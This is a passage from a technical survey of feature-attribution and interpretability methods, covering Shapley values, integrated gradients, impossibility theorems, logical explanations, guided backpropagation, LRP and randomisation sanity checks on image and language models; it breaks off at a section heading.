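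Integrated gradients got valid uniqueness theorems six years after the paper that first claimed one. Its formula and heatmaps did not change when the first proof was found to be flawed or when valid proofs replaced it.

### A correct division that credits the wrong feature

None of these axioms involves the target. In Example B of Haufe and colleagues, with all means set to zero, X₁ = Y − X₂, and the model f = x₁ + x₂ recovers Y by cancelling the suppressor variable X₂.

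Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, so X₁ is −2. To compute Shapley values, we start from the average input, (0, 0), and add the features one at a time. If we add x₁ first, the output goes from 0 to −2, and adding x₂ then raises it to 1. If we add x₂ first, the output goes from 0 to 3, and adding x₁ then lowers it to 1. In both orders x₁ contributes −2 and x₂ contributes 3, so those are their Shapley values. Integrated gradients gives the same scores.

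The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the larger one belongs to X₂, which is unrelated to Y. The feature that carries information about Y has a negative score, although Y is above its average. These scores don't violate any axiom. The dummy axiom doesn't require a score of zero for X₂, because f changes when x₂ does. Haufe and colleagues describe axioms of this kind as sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation.

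The same formula gives different scores if we define an unknown feature differently. The dataset also contains the input (−3, 3), which has the same X₂ but a Y of 0. If we use it as the baseline, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The observational rule from the previous section instead fills in unknown features with values that normally occur alongside the known ones. If Y and X₂ are normally distributed with equal variances, the expected output is −1 when we know only X₁ and 0 when we know only X₂, so the Shapley formula gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

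| What stands in for unknown features | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average input, (0, 0) | −2 | 3 |
| An input with the same X₂ and Y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Values that normally occur with the known ones | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the uniqueness theorem applies equally to all of them. A scientist would probably want the second row, but to choose that baseline she would already have to know that X₂ is a nuisance.

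### Many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, think this variety leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". They especially criticize the observational rule, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP. Under that rule, the axioms hold for the value function v, but v depends on the data as well as the model, so the axioms may not hold for the model itself. This is why body mass index got a score in the previous section from a model that didn't use it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a linear example in which an unused feature scores as much as a used one.

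Sundararajan and Najmi tried the observational rule on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten measurements, but the other seven also got non-zero scores. They also point out that when no two patients share an exact value, any single measurement identifies the patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so on average every feature gets the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Treating similar values as equal helps, but they found no principled way to decide how similar the values must be.

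Some researchers prefer to replace unknown features with the values in a single baseline, which always gives a score of zero to features the model doesn't use. In practice, many SHAP calculations don't follow the observational definition, because Lundberg and Lee's approximations often assume that the features are independent, which turns the observational rule into the interventional one.

Using a single baseline also causes problems. For photographs, people often use a black image as the baseline. The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) in integrated gradients is then zero for every black pixel, so a blackbird's feathers score zero even if the network recognises the bird by them. Lundstrom and colleagues list several proposed remedies, such as averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, or using training images as baselines. None of the axioms gives a reason to choose one of these remedies over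 another.

### The impossibility theorem

A defender of these methods could reply that the scores at least describe the model correctly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that they can fail at this too. Imagine someone who sees feature j's score for an input x and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature moved by at most δ. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve her chances. The theorem has four conditions:

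- The scores are complete: they add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baseline (which may be one input or a distribution of inputs).
- They are linear in a weak sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline puts some probability outside the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. Within the range it includes any behaviour the user wants to tell apart, and outside the range it can continue that behaviour with straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

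SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Now take two behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the scores. Call the rule's lowest probability of being right among the rising models its specificity, and its lowest probability of being right among the falling models its sensitivity. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which ignores the scores completely, already reaches this limit.

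One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the input be 2, the baseline 0 and δ = 1/2. Completeness then forces the score to be f(2) − f(0). Between 1.5 and 2.5, let one model be f(z) = z, which rises, and the other f(z) = 4 − z, which falls. Both equal 2 at the input. Outside that range we can choose their values freely, so we make both equal 1 at the baseline. Both models then have a score of 1, so we can't tell from the score which one we have. By choosing other values for f(0), we can give either model any score. With more features, we use models that depend only on feature j, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

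This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is more common. The first is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from that of the true slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

The second is an experiment. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved features by up to 10% of their range, and tested whether the scores could predict which direction raised the output and which features affected it most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method did much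 better than guessing. But the image tests were about individual pixels, and people rarely use a heatmap to learn about one pixel, so the tabular results seem more relevant.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly blame completeness. In cost sharing, the shares have to add up to the total because the whole bill must be paid. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness with a similar case, a model that estimates insurance premiums. A customer may well want to see the total premium broken down. The loan applicant only wants to know what to change, so she has no use for a total.

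Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because a criterion either applies or doesn't and can't change by a small amount. But the conclusion still doesn't follow. If either of two criteria alone raises the hazard ratio by 0.2, and both together leave it unchanged, each has a Shapley value of exactly zero.

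Simpler procedures escape the theorem if they start from the user's question. For sufficiently small changes to a feature, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds from one that doesn't. For larger changes, one can simply run the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters within a range of width δ, try n random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes. This never gives a false alarm. If the model's slope never exceeds L, it detects a change of size ε with probability

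1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% range and a 1% change in output, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features move together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. Such a test can support only a claim about the model. In Example B, it would correctly show that f depends on x₂.

### Explanations as logical guarantees

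Other researchers give up scores and ask for a guarantee that a computer can prove. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, whose co-authors include Joao Marques-Silva, define a set S of features as sufficient for the prediction c at an input v if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if you drop any of them. In one example, a model predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. For a married man with a high-school education who works in sales, the explanation consists of his education, marital status, occupation and relationship ("husband"). Once these are fixed, the prediction stays the same whatever the person's sex and working hours.

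This definition handles the two-feature network well. If each feature can be 0 or 1, then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 are each sufficient for an output of 1. The network therefore has two explanations with one feature each, whereas occlusion gave both features a score of zero. The definition doesn't help with suppressors. If a model predicts the sign of x₁ + x₂ in Example B, and either feature can take any value, then only the two together are sufficient, so the explanation includes the suppressor x₂.

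Sufficient sets can also contradict Shapley values. Take a model with two features that are 0 or 1, each equally likely. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone is sufficient to determine the output. But the average output is 1.5, and the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂. Someone who reads a zero as "irrelevant" would dismiss the only feature that matters for this input. The Shapley values differ from what the sufficient set suggests because they also reflect the model's outputs for inputs where x₁ = 0.

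One repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Then x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The axioms hold for both value functions, so the improvement in the scores comes from the definition of sufficiency.

Yu and colleagues used the definition to grade LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the prediction. LIME and SHAP score every feature, so the researchers tested for sufficiency using only the features whose scores had the right sign to support the decision. They used 62 versions of 24 small tabular datasets and three kinds of model: decision lists (chains of if-then rules), boosted trees, and binarised neural networks. Each cell in the table gives two figures for the share of correct explanations. The first counts every combination of feature values as possible, and the second excludes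 combinations, such as an unmarried husband, that break rules found in the data.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 6%, then 31% | 38%, then 61% | 8%, then 48% |
| SHAP | 49%, then 92% | 73%, then 94% | 59%, then 95% |
| Anchor | 24%, then 74% | 14%, then 73% | 7%, then 70% |

Much of the apparent error thus came from inputs describing people who couldn't exist, so the first figures make the heuristic methods look worse than they would be in use. LIME and SHAP also weren't designed to find sufficient sets. Longer lists pass the test more easily, since the set of all features is always sufficient, and most of the correct explanations were much longer than they needed to be. SHAP's 95% is therefore hard to interpret. Anchor's 70% is a fairer measure because Anchor is designed to find sets that are close to sufficient.

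Using rules to exclude impossible combinations made the logical explanations shorter. For the binarised networks on a census dataset, the average length of the shortest explanation fell from 7.5 features to 3.0. The guarantee then holds only if the rules are correct, and they were about 99% accurate on data held back from the search for them.

The rules had the opposite effect on contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can flip the prediction if they change. Without the rules, changing one feature was often enough, because the changed input could describe a newly married man who was still "not in family". Adding the rules made some explanations grow from one feature to 14 or 15.

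In these experiments, an abductive explanation took about 0.2 seconds or less on average, compared with three minutes for SHAP on the binarised networks, although SHAP was faster on boosted trees. But the largest network had hidden layers of only 64, 32, 24 and 2 units. To prove that a set of features is sufficient, the program has to rule out every counterexample among the values of the remaining features, and 30 remaining yes-or-no features already allow about a billion combinations. Solvers can often skip most of them. But a network can encode any logical formula, with one input per variable, and checking whether its output is always "false" is then the same as checking whether the formula has no solution. All known algorithms for that problem take exponential time in the worst case.

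For images, the size of an explanation may be a bigger obstacle than the time needed to compute it. The pixels outside a sufficient set can take any values, including ones that form a different object. The explanation of a photograph might therefore have to include most of its pixels, unless there is a good description of which images are possible.

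## Theory supplied after a method is in use

Researchers used guided backpropagation and LRP, and published conclusions that relied on them, before theorists worked out what the methods compute. A later theory can weaken those conclusions, but whether it can strengthen them is less obvious.

### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets the signal travelling back from the output to zero wherever it is negative at a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet does the same, but also lets the signal through ReLUs that the input did not activate. Both methods produce crisp outlines of the object, while the plain gradient looks speckled.

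Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) point out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the linear approximation used to justify the gradient can't explain this difference, because all three methods give the same map in a linear model.

They analysed a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch of an image, and gave it random weights. For a patch y, the signal that comes back from a class score is

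Σᵢ h(Vᵢ) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·y > 0]

Here wᵢ is a filter, Vᵢ is the weight from that filter to the class score, and the bracket is 1 if the filter responded to the patch and 0 otherwise. The function h leaves Vᵢ unchanged for the gradient and sets negative values to zero for guided backpropagation.

With many filters, the sum is close to the average of h(V) times the average of the responding filters, up to a constant factor. Random filters that respond to y point partly in y's direction, and their other components cancel, so their average is a multiple of y. For the gradient, the average of h(V) is zero because V is negative as often as positive, so only noise remains. For guided backpropagation, the average is positive, so the method reproduces the patch. It does this for every patch and every class, even though the network is untrained.

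In experiments, a random network with 256 filters produced a recognisable image of a cat. DeconvNet also reconstructed the cat once the network had max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Small filters matter a great deal. A network in which every unit took in the whole image gave a worse reconstruction with 70,000 hidden units than a network with 64 small filters did.

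The mathematical argument is looser for trained networks. Their filters respond mainly to edges and similar patterns, so guided backpropagation redraws only part of the image. The experiments still support this account. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that a trained network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Randomising the final layers also had little effect on the guided backpropagation map.

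This removes the support for any claim based on a guided backpropagation map showing the right object, because the map would have shown the object's edges whatever the network's output. Such claims may still be true, and a map can still indicate which edges get through the early filters.

### How the later layers drop out

Leon Sixt, who had found an error in the proof of Nie and colleagues' first theorem, went on to show that the problem was wider. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a range of methods that replace the gradient with some other backward rule. Several use the z⁺-rule, a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions:

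Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ over all the lower units.

Suppose each layer has two units. The rule sends 70% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and it splits the second unit's relevance 40% to 60%. If all the relevance starts on the first top unit, the split after one layer is 70:30, and if it starts on the second, the split is 40:60. If the next layers use the same percentages, the two splits become 61:39 and 52:48 after two layers, and 58:42 and 56:44 after three, so the starting unit soon makes almost no difference.

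Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general, under mild conditions. Each layer's splits form a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers, including the one that separates "cat" from "dog", can then change only the heatmap's overall scale, which most software removes by rescaling.

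The researchers tested the methods on 200 photographs, comparing each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the affected methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. The affected methods also failed a test in which the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones. Of the modified rules, only DeepLIFT and LRP's ε-rule were unaffected. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it failed too when the researchers removed that feature.

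Sixt and colleagues suggest that so few people had noticed the fault because it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation, and because the standard test photographs each contain only one kind of object. They add that the fault may not matter in some applications. In work on Alzheimer's disease, for example, simple local features of a brain scan are enough to predict the disease, and the scan contains little conflicting evidence. This is a fair defence of the conclusion that those features are informative, but a weaker defence of using the heatmap as evidence, since the map for "healthy" might have looked the same.

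The explanation of the failure is still changing. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that guided backpropagation doesn't multiply non-negative matrices, so Sixt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. The paper offers a single account of guided backpropagation, the z⁺-rule and a related method, and claims that this account needs milder assumptions. It also cites the finding that many of these methods do well on occlusion-type tests while barely responding to changes in the weights, so a good deletion score wouldn't have exposed the problem.

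### A foundation for LRP

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the choice among LRP's rules had been "mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification". To provide one, they set out to derive the rules from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there.

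The derivation starts with a root point x̃, an input near x for which the output is zero. For a network that detects buildings, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred. Since f(x̃) = 0, the expansion is

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and each term of the sum is a feature's score. For a deep network, a good root point is hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time, starting at the output and passing the scores down.

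A single unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this produces LRP's rules. At the input (3, 1) it outputs 2, and its slopes are 1 and −1. Any point where x₁ = x₂ can serve as a root. If the root is (t, t), x₁ gets a score of 3 − t and x₂ gets t − 1.

| Root point | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Resulting rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | ε-rule |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | z⁺-rule |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | w²-rule (shares by squared weight) |

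The scores add up to 2 in every row, and other values of t give all the other ways to split 2. Requiring non-negative scores still permits everything from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Montavon and colleagues chose the root according to the values a unit's inputs can take, which gives the z⁺-rule, for example, when inputs are never negative. Their formal test of correctness required scores to be non-negative and add up to the output. They conceded that a map would pass if it gave every pixel an equal share, or if it gave everything to the first pixel. They thought the rest of the meaning had to come from the choice of algorithm.

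Their proofs cover a network with one layer of ReLUs. For deeper networks, they assumed that a unit's relevance is its activity times a roughly constant factor, although that factor depends on the layers above.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined the general theory. A ReLU network is made up of regions in which it is exactly linear, and they proved that working layer by layer doesn't let the root points leave the input's own region. Inside that region there are two cases:

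- If the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the result is the gradient times the difference between the input and its root. With a root of zero, this is gradient times input, the kind of unstable score the theory was meant to improve on.
- If the root points move with the input, their rate of movement enters the scores. The theory doesn't limit that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

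They also used a small random network and 1,000 inputs to check where the usual rules place root points. Every rule placed some root points outside the input's region. One untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but this test doesn't measure how large the error is in trained networks.

### What had supported LRP

LRP's supporters had cited this theory as a reason to trust the method. Sixt and Landgraf quote a claim from a 2022 overview that LRP has a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Researchers had also used explanations based on deep Taylor decomposition in geoscience, and to check a model that judges the well-being of laboratory mice from their faces.

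A theory that permits every rule gives no reason to prefer one of them. In practice, people chose rules by their results. In their later tutorial, Montavon and colleagues report that one setting worked well on one image network and another setting was more stable on a deeper network. They recommend applying LRP to the kinds of model where it has succeeded before. On handwritten digits, their preferred rules did better than the gradient in a deletion test and produced scores that changed more smoothly as a digit moved across the image.

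They also advise using few fully connected layers, because LRP spreads relevance too widely in them. Sixt and colleagues' theorem explains why, since the splits mix fastest in such layers. Practitioners had found this effect of the problem, and a partial fix, by trial and error. They now commonly use the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional ones. The map then changes with the class, but according to Sixt and colleagues the change mostly brightens or dims whole areas.

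Even a test with known answers can make a method look better than it is. Arras and colleagues had found that the z⁺-rule highlighted the correct object when a network answered questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The map stayed the same when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer, but moved to other objects when they changed the question. They trace this to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features halfway through, so that the features of objects matching the question are amplified. The maps located the object the question was about, but couldn't show why the network gave one answer rather than another.

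### Rules that turn out to be the same

Some later theory proves that two methods are the same, or identifies a quantity that a method approximates. The simplest example is Ancona and colleagues' result that LRP's ε-rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. The proof takes a few lines if we ignore the tiny ε. Suppose that each unit j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative is 1. For the layer below, the rule gives

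Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

If unit j is active, xⱼ equals zⱼ and the two cancel. If it is inactive, xⱼ is zero and the term vanishes. This leaves

Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ (active units only) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the last step is the chain rule. The lower layer therefore has the same property, and so does every layer down to the input.

We can check this with a network that outputs the larger of two non-negative numbers, adapted from one in Montavon and colleagues' tutorial:

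f = ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At (3, 1) the three units output 2, 0 and 4, so f = 3 and their relevances are 1, 0 and 2. The ε-rule splits the first unit's relevance into 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, and the third unit's into 1.5 and 0.5. The totals are 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The gradient is (1, 0), so gradient times input gives the same scores.

Lundberg and Lee described DeepLIFT as an approximation to Shapley values that assumes a linear network and independent features. The quality of the approximation depends on which of DeepLIFT's two rules for ReLUs one uses. Rescale, the rule described in the first section, uses a single ratio for each unit. RevealCancel separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down, and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups could be added, which is the Shapley formula for two players.

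In the table, the second network is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), which has the same output as the first for all non-negative inputs. The baseline is zero.

| Method | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input, ε-rule, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| z⁺-rule | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 |

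The z⁺-rule matches the Shapley values in the first network only because of how that network is connected, and it doesn't match them in the second. Testing only the first network could therefore wrongly suggest that the rule computes Shapley values. RevealCancel matches them in both networks, but in larger networks its groups can contain many features, and the match need not hold.

### Methods as answers to different questions

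*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) covers far more methods. It expands the model into a sum of terms, some involving one feature and some involving several, and treats each method as a way of sharing them out. Take f = x₁ + 3x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The first term belongs to x₁, so the methods can differ only over the second, which is worth 3:

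- Occlusion gives the whole 3 to each feature, for totals of 4 and 3.
- Gradient times input multiplies the 3 by each feature's exponent, for totals of 7 and 3.
- Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, for totals of 3 and 1.
- The Shapley value divides it equally, for totals of 2.5 and 1.5.

The expansion shows that the first two methods count the shared term more than once. It does not settle the choice between the other two, because it does not determine whether x₁ deserves more credit for being squared. The account also fits smooth functions best, since an ordinary Taylor expansion of a ReLU network holds only as far as the nearest kink.

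*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats several methods as ways of fitting a simple function to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. It proves a "no free lunch" theorem that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple function of the same kind can achieve over all inputs. The proof finds an input where the explanation's error is at least d and uses the line from the original input to that point as the new neighbourhood.

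The one-feature network from the first section, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), illustrates this. Near x = 2, a flat line fits perfectly, which corresponds to the gradient's score of 0, but the same line is wrong by 1 at x = 0. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, the best straight line has slope ½ and is wrong by at most ¼. Multiplying that slope by the change of 2 in x gives DeepLIFT's score of 1.

### Whether a later proof justifies an old result

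A later theory can weaken old results more easily than it can strengthen them. Proving that a map would have looked the same if a claim were false is enough to show that the map isn't evidence for the claim. Nie and colleagues did this for guided backpropagation.

A theorem supports an old result only if it applies to both the network studied and the claim made about it. The proof about the ε-rule applies to every ReLU network, so every earlier ε-rule heatmap of such a network was a correct map of gradient times input. But researchers usually wanted to claim that the network relied on a certain object, and as evidence for that claim, the heatmaps have all the known faults of gradient times input.

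Other theorems have conditions that researchers could check retrospectively. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient at one input gives no information about a model's behaviour elsewhere if the model could be any polynomial, because whatever labels the other points have, some polynomial fits them and has that gradient. The gradient is informative if it is bounded and can't change too quickly. For example, if the slope in some direction is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the output must be higher after any step shorter than 1 in that direction. Showing that an old network met such a condition would provide a justification that the original work lacked, though only for a claim about the model near that input.

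Without such a check, the theory only explains why a finding held. Erasing the copyright tag tests whether the horse classifier in the first section relied on it, and the result doesn't depend on deep Taylor decomposition. A better theory of LRP might explain why the heatmaps picked out the tag, and could help people judge whether to trust LRP on the next classifier.

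## Tests on random networks and on problems with known answers

Researchers can test an attribution method without knowing why it works, and they have done so in two ways. One is a randomised control, in which they apply the method to a network with random weights or labels to see whether it reports something when there is nothing to find. The other is to apply it to a problem in which they have planted the right answer, or ground truth, and check whether the method finds it.

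### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomised controls for heatmaps. The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and computes a new heatmap after each step. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned. The label test trains a second network on the same training images with their labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it had memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy, but such a network does no better than chance on new images. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

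They ran the parameter test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and both tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. The gradient changed substantially, and so did GradCAM, which adds up the responses of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its gradient. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by guided backpropagation's, hardly changed in the parameter test. An edge detector, which needs no network or training data, produced very similar pictures.

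For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. In the maps for one photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of several layers, and correlations that ignored the signs also showed a resemblance to the original map. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

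Suppose 20% of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of normally distributed weights with mean zero. The two maps have an expected correlation of zero. If we take absolute values, the correlation rises to about 0.58, because both maps are zero wherever the image is 0.

### Objections to the parameter test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights it may be correct for the trained network and also resemble a random network's map. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one task, each image contained two small photographs in random positions, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on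 the photograph from the first group.

The network they trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random network. The method therefore passed a test it had failed on ordinary images. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation redraws the image. The early layers determine what the method redraws, and Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks that would make training change those layers. But their evidence is a set of example maps, which shows that the method can pass, but not how often it does.

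Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure and to the order of randomisation. A common measure, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A "method" that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of the reason why the gradient does so well.

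The order matters because the test randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot either, and a correct map will give the grass a score of zero before and after the upper layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of an image network, LRP still highlighted a golf flagstick, ball and hole but not the grass. In another network, which had connections that bypass layers, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly related to the original ones, so a correct map should have changed very little.

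This is a good defence of maps that survive partial randomisation, but not of maps that survive when every layer is random.

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the highest-scoring regions. They see this as a reason to doubt the parameter test, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the blurring test, since blurring the regions highlighted by a map that only follows the object's edges would also blur the object and lower the output.

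A map that looks the same for a completely random network still isn't evidence of what the trained network learned, and Yona and Greenfeld accept this. But the objections undermine ranking methods by how much their maps change, or rejecting a method everywhere because it failed on one dataset. Passing the test also means very little if noise can pass it.

Researchers still infer too much when a method passes the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising an image classifier's weights changed its maps a lot, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

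### Random language models

The same problem affects methods that look inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model that converts each word into a list of numbers and updates the lists layer by layer. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the lists for each sentence. Several principal components (the directions in which the averages varied most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, also predicted this better than chance.

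The probe can probably detect sentiment in a random network because even a random network gives different words different numbers, so a sentence containing "awful" will have a different average from one containing "superb". The probe correctly shows that the numbers contain information about sentiment, but this information was already in the words, so the result doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

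Méloux and colleagues suggest comparing every finding with the same analysis of many randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

They tried this on three probing results, with 20 random networks each:

- Sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 sentences: every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
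- Parts of speech in BERT, using 500 sentences: only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always guessing the commonest label.
- The latitude and longitude of named places, in a small language model called Pythia-160m: the final layers clearly beat the random networks.

Only some of the findings survived the control. The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, since 1,000 sentences is a small sample and the later layers were starting to outperform the random networks. The test is also coarse, because with 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer therefore passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. With a standard correction for testing BERT's 12 layers, at least 239 random networks would be needed for any layer to pass.

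Randomising different parts of a network tests different things. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the start) and randomised only the later layers, which tests what those layers add to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested what the whole network had learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild one layer's activity from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero at any time. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one recognisable concept.

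To check this automatically, a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict whether the words marked in some passages are where the latent was active. If its predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, sampling 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. But scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so that the network had no consistent information about words.

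The overlap probably arises because a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't grow in this way. The two kinds of network therefore differed in a way that the interpretability score didn't capture.

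Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the score did separate trained one-layer networks from random ones, and they found a larger gap in their own smallest models. They also cite work on networks trained on chess games, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because most of its concepts, like most of its words, are rare, so even a random network passes on structure that looks meaningful. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found what a trained network has learned, not that autoencoders fail to find it.

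### Removing features and retraining

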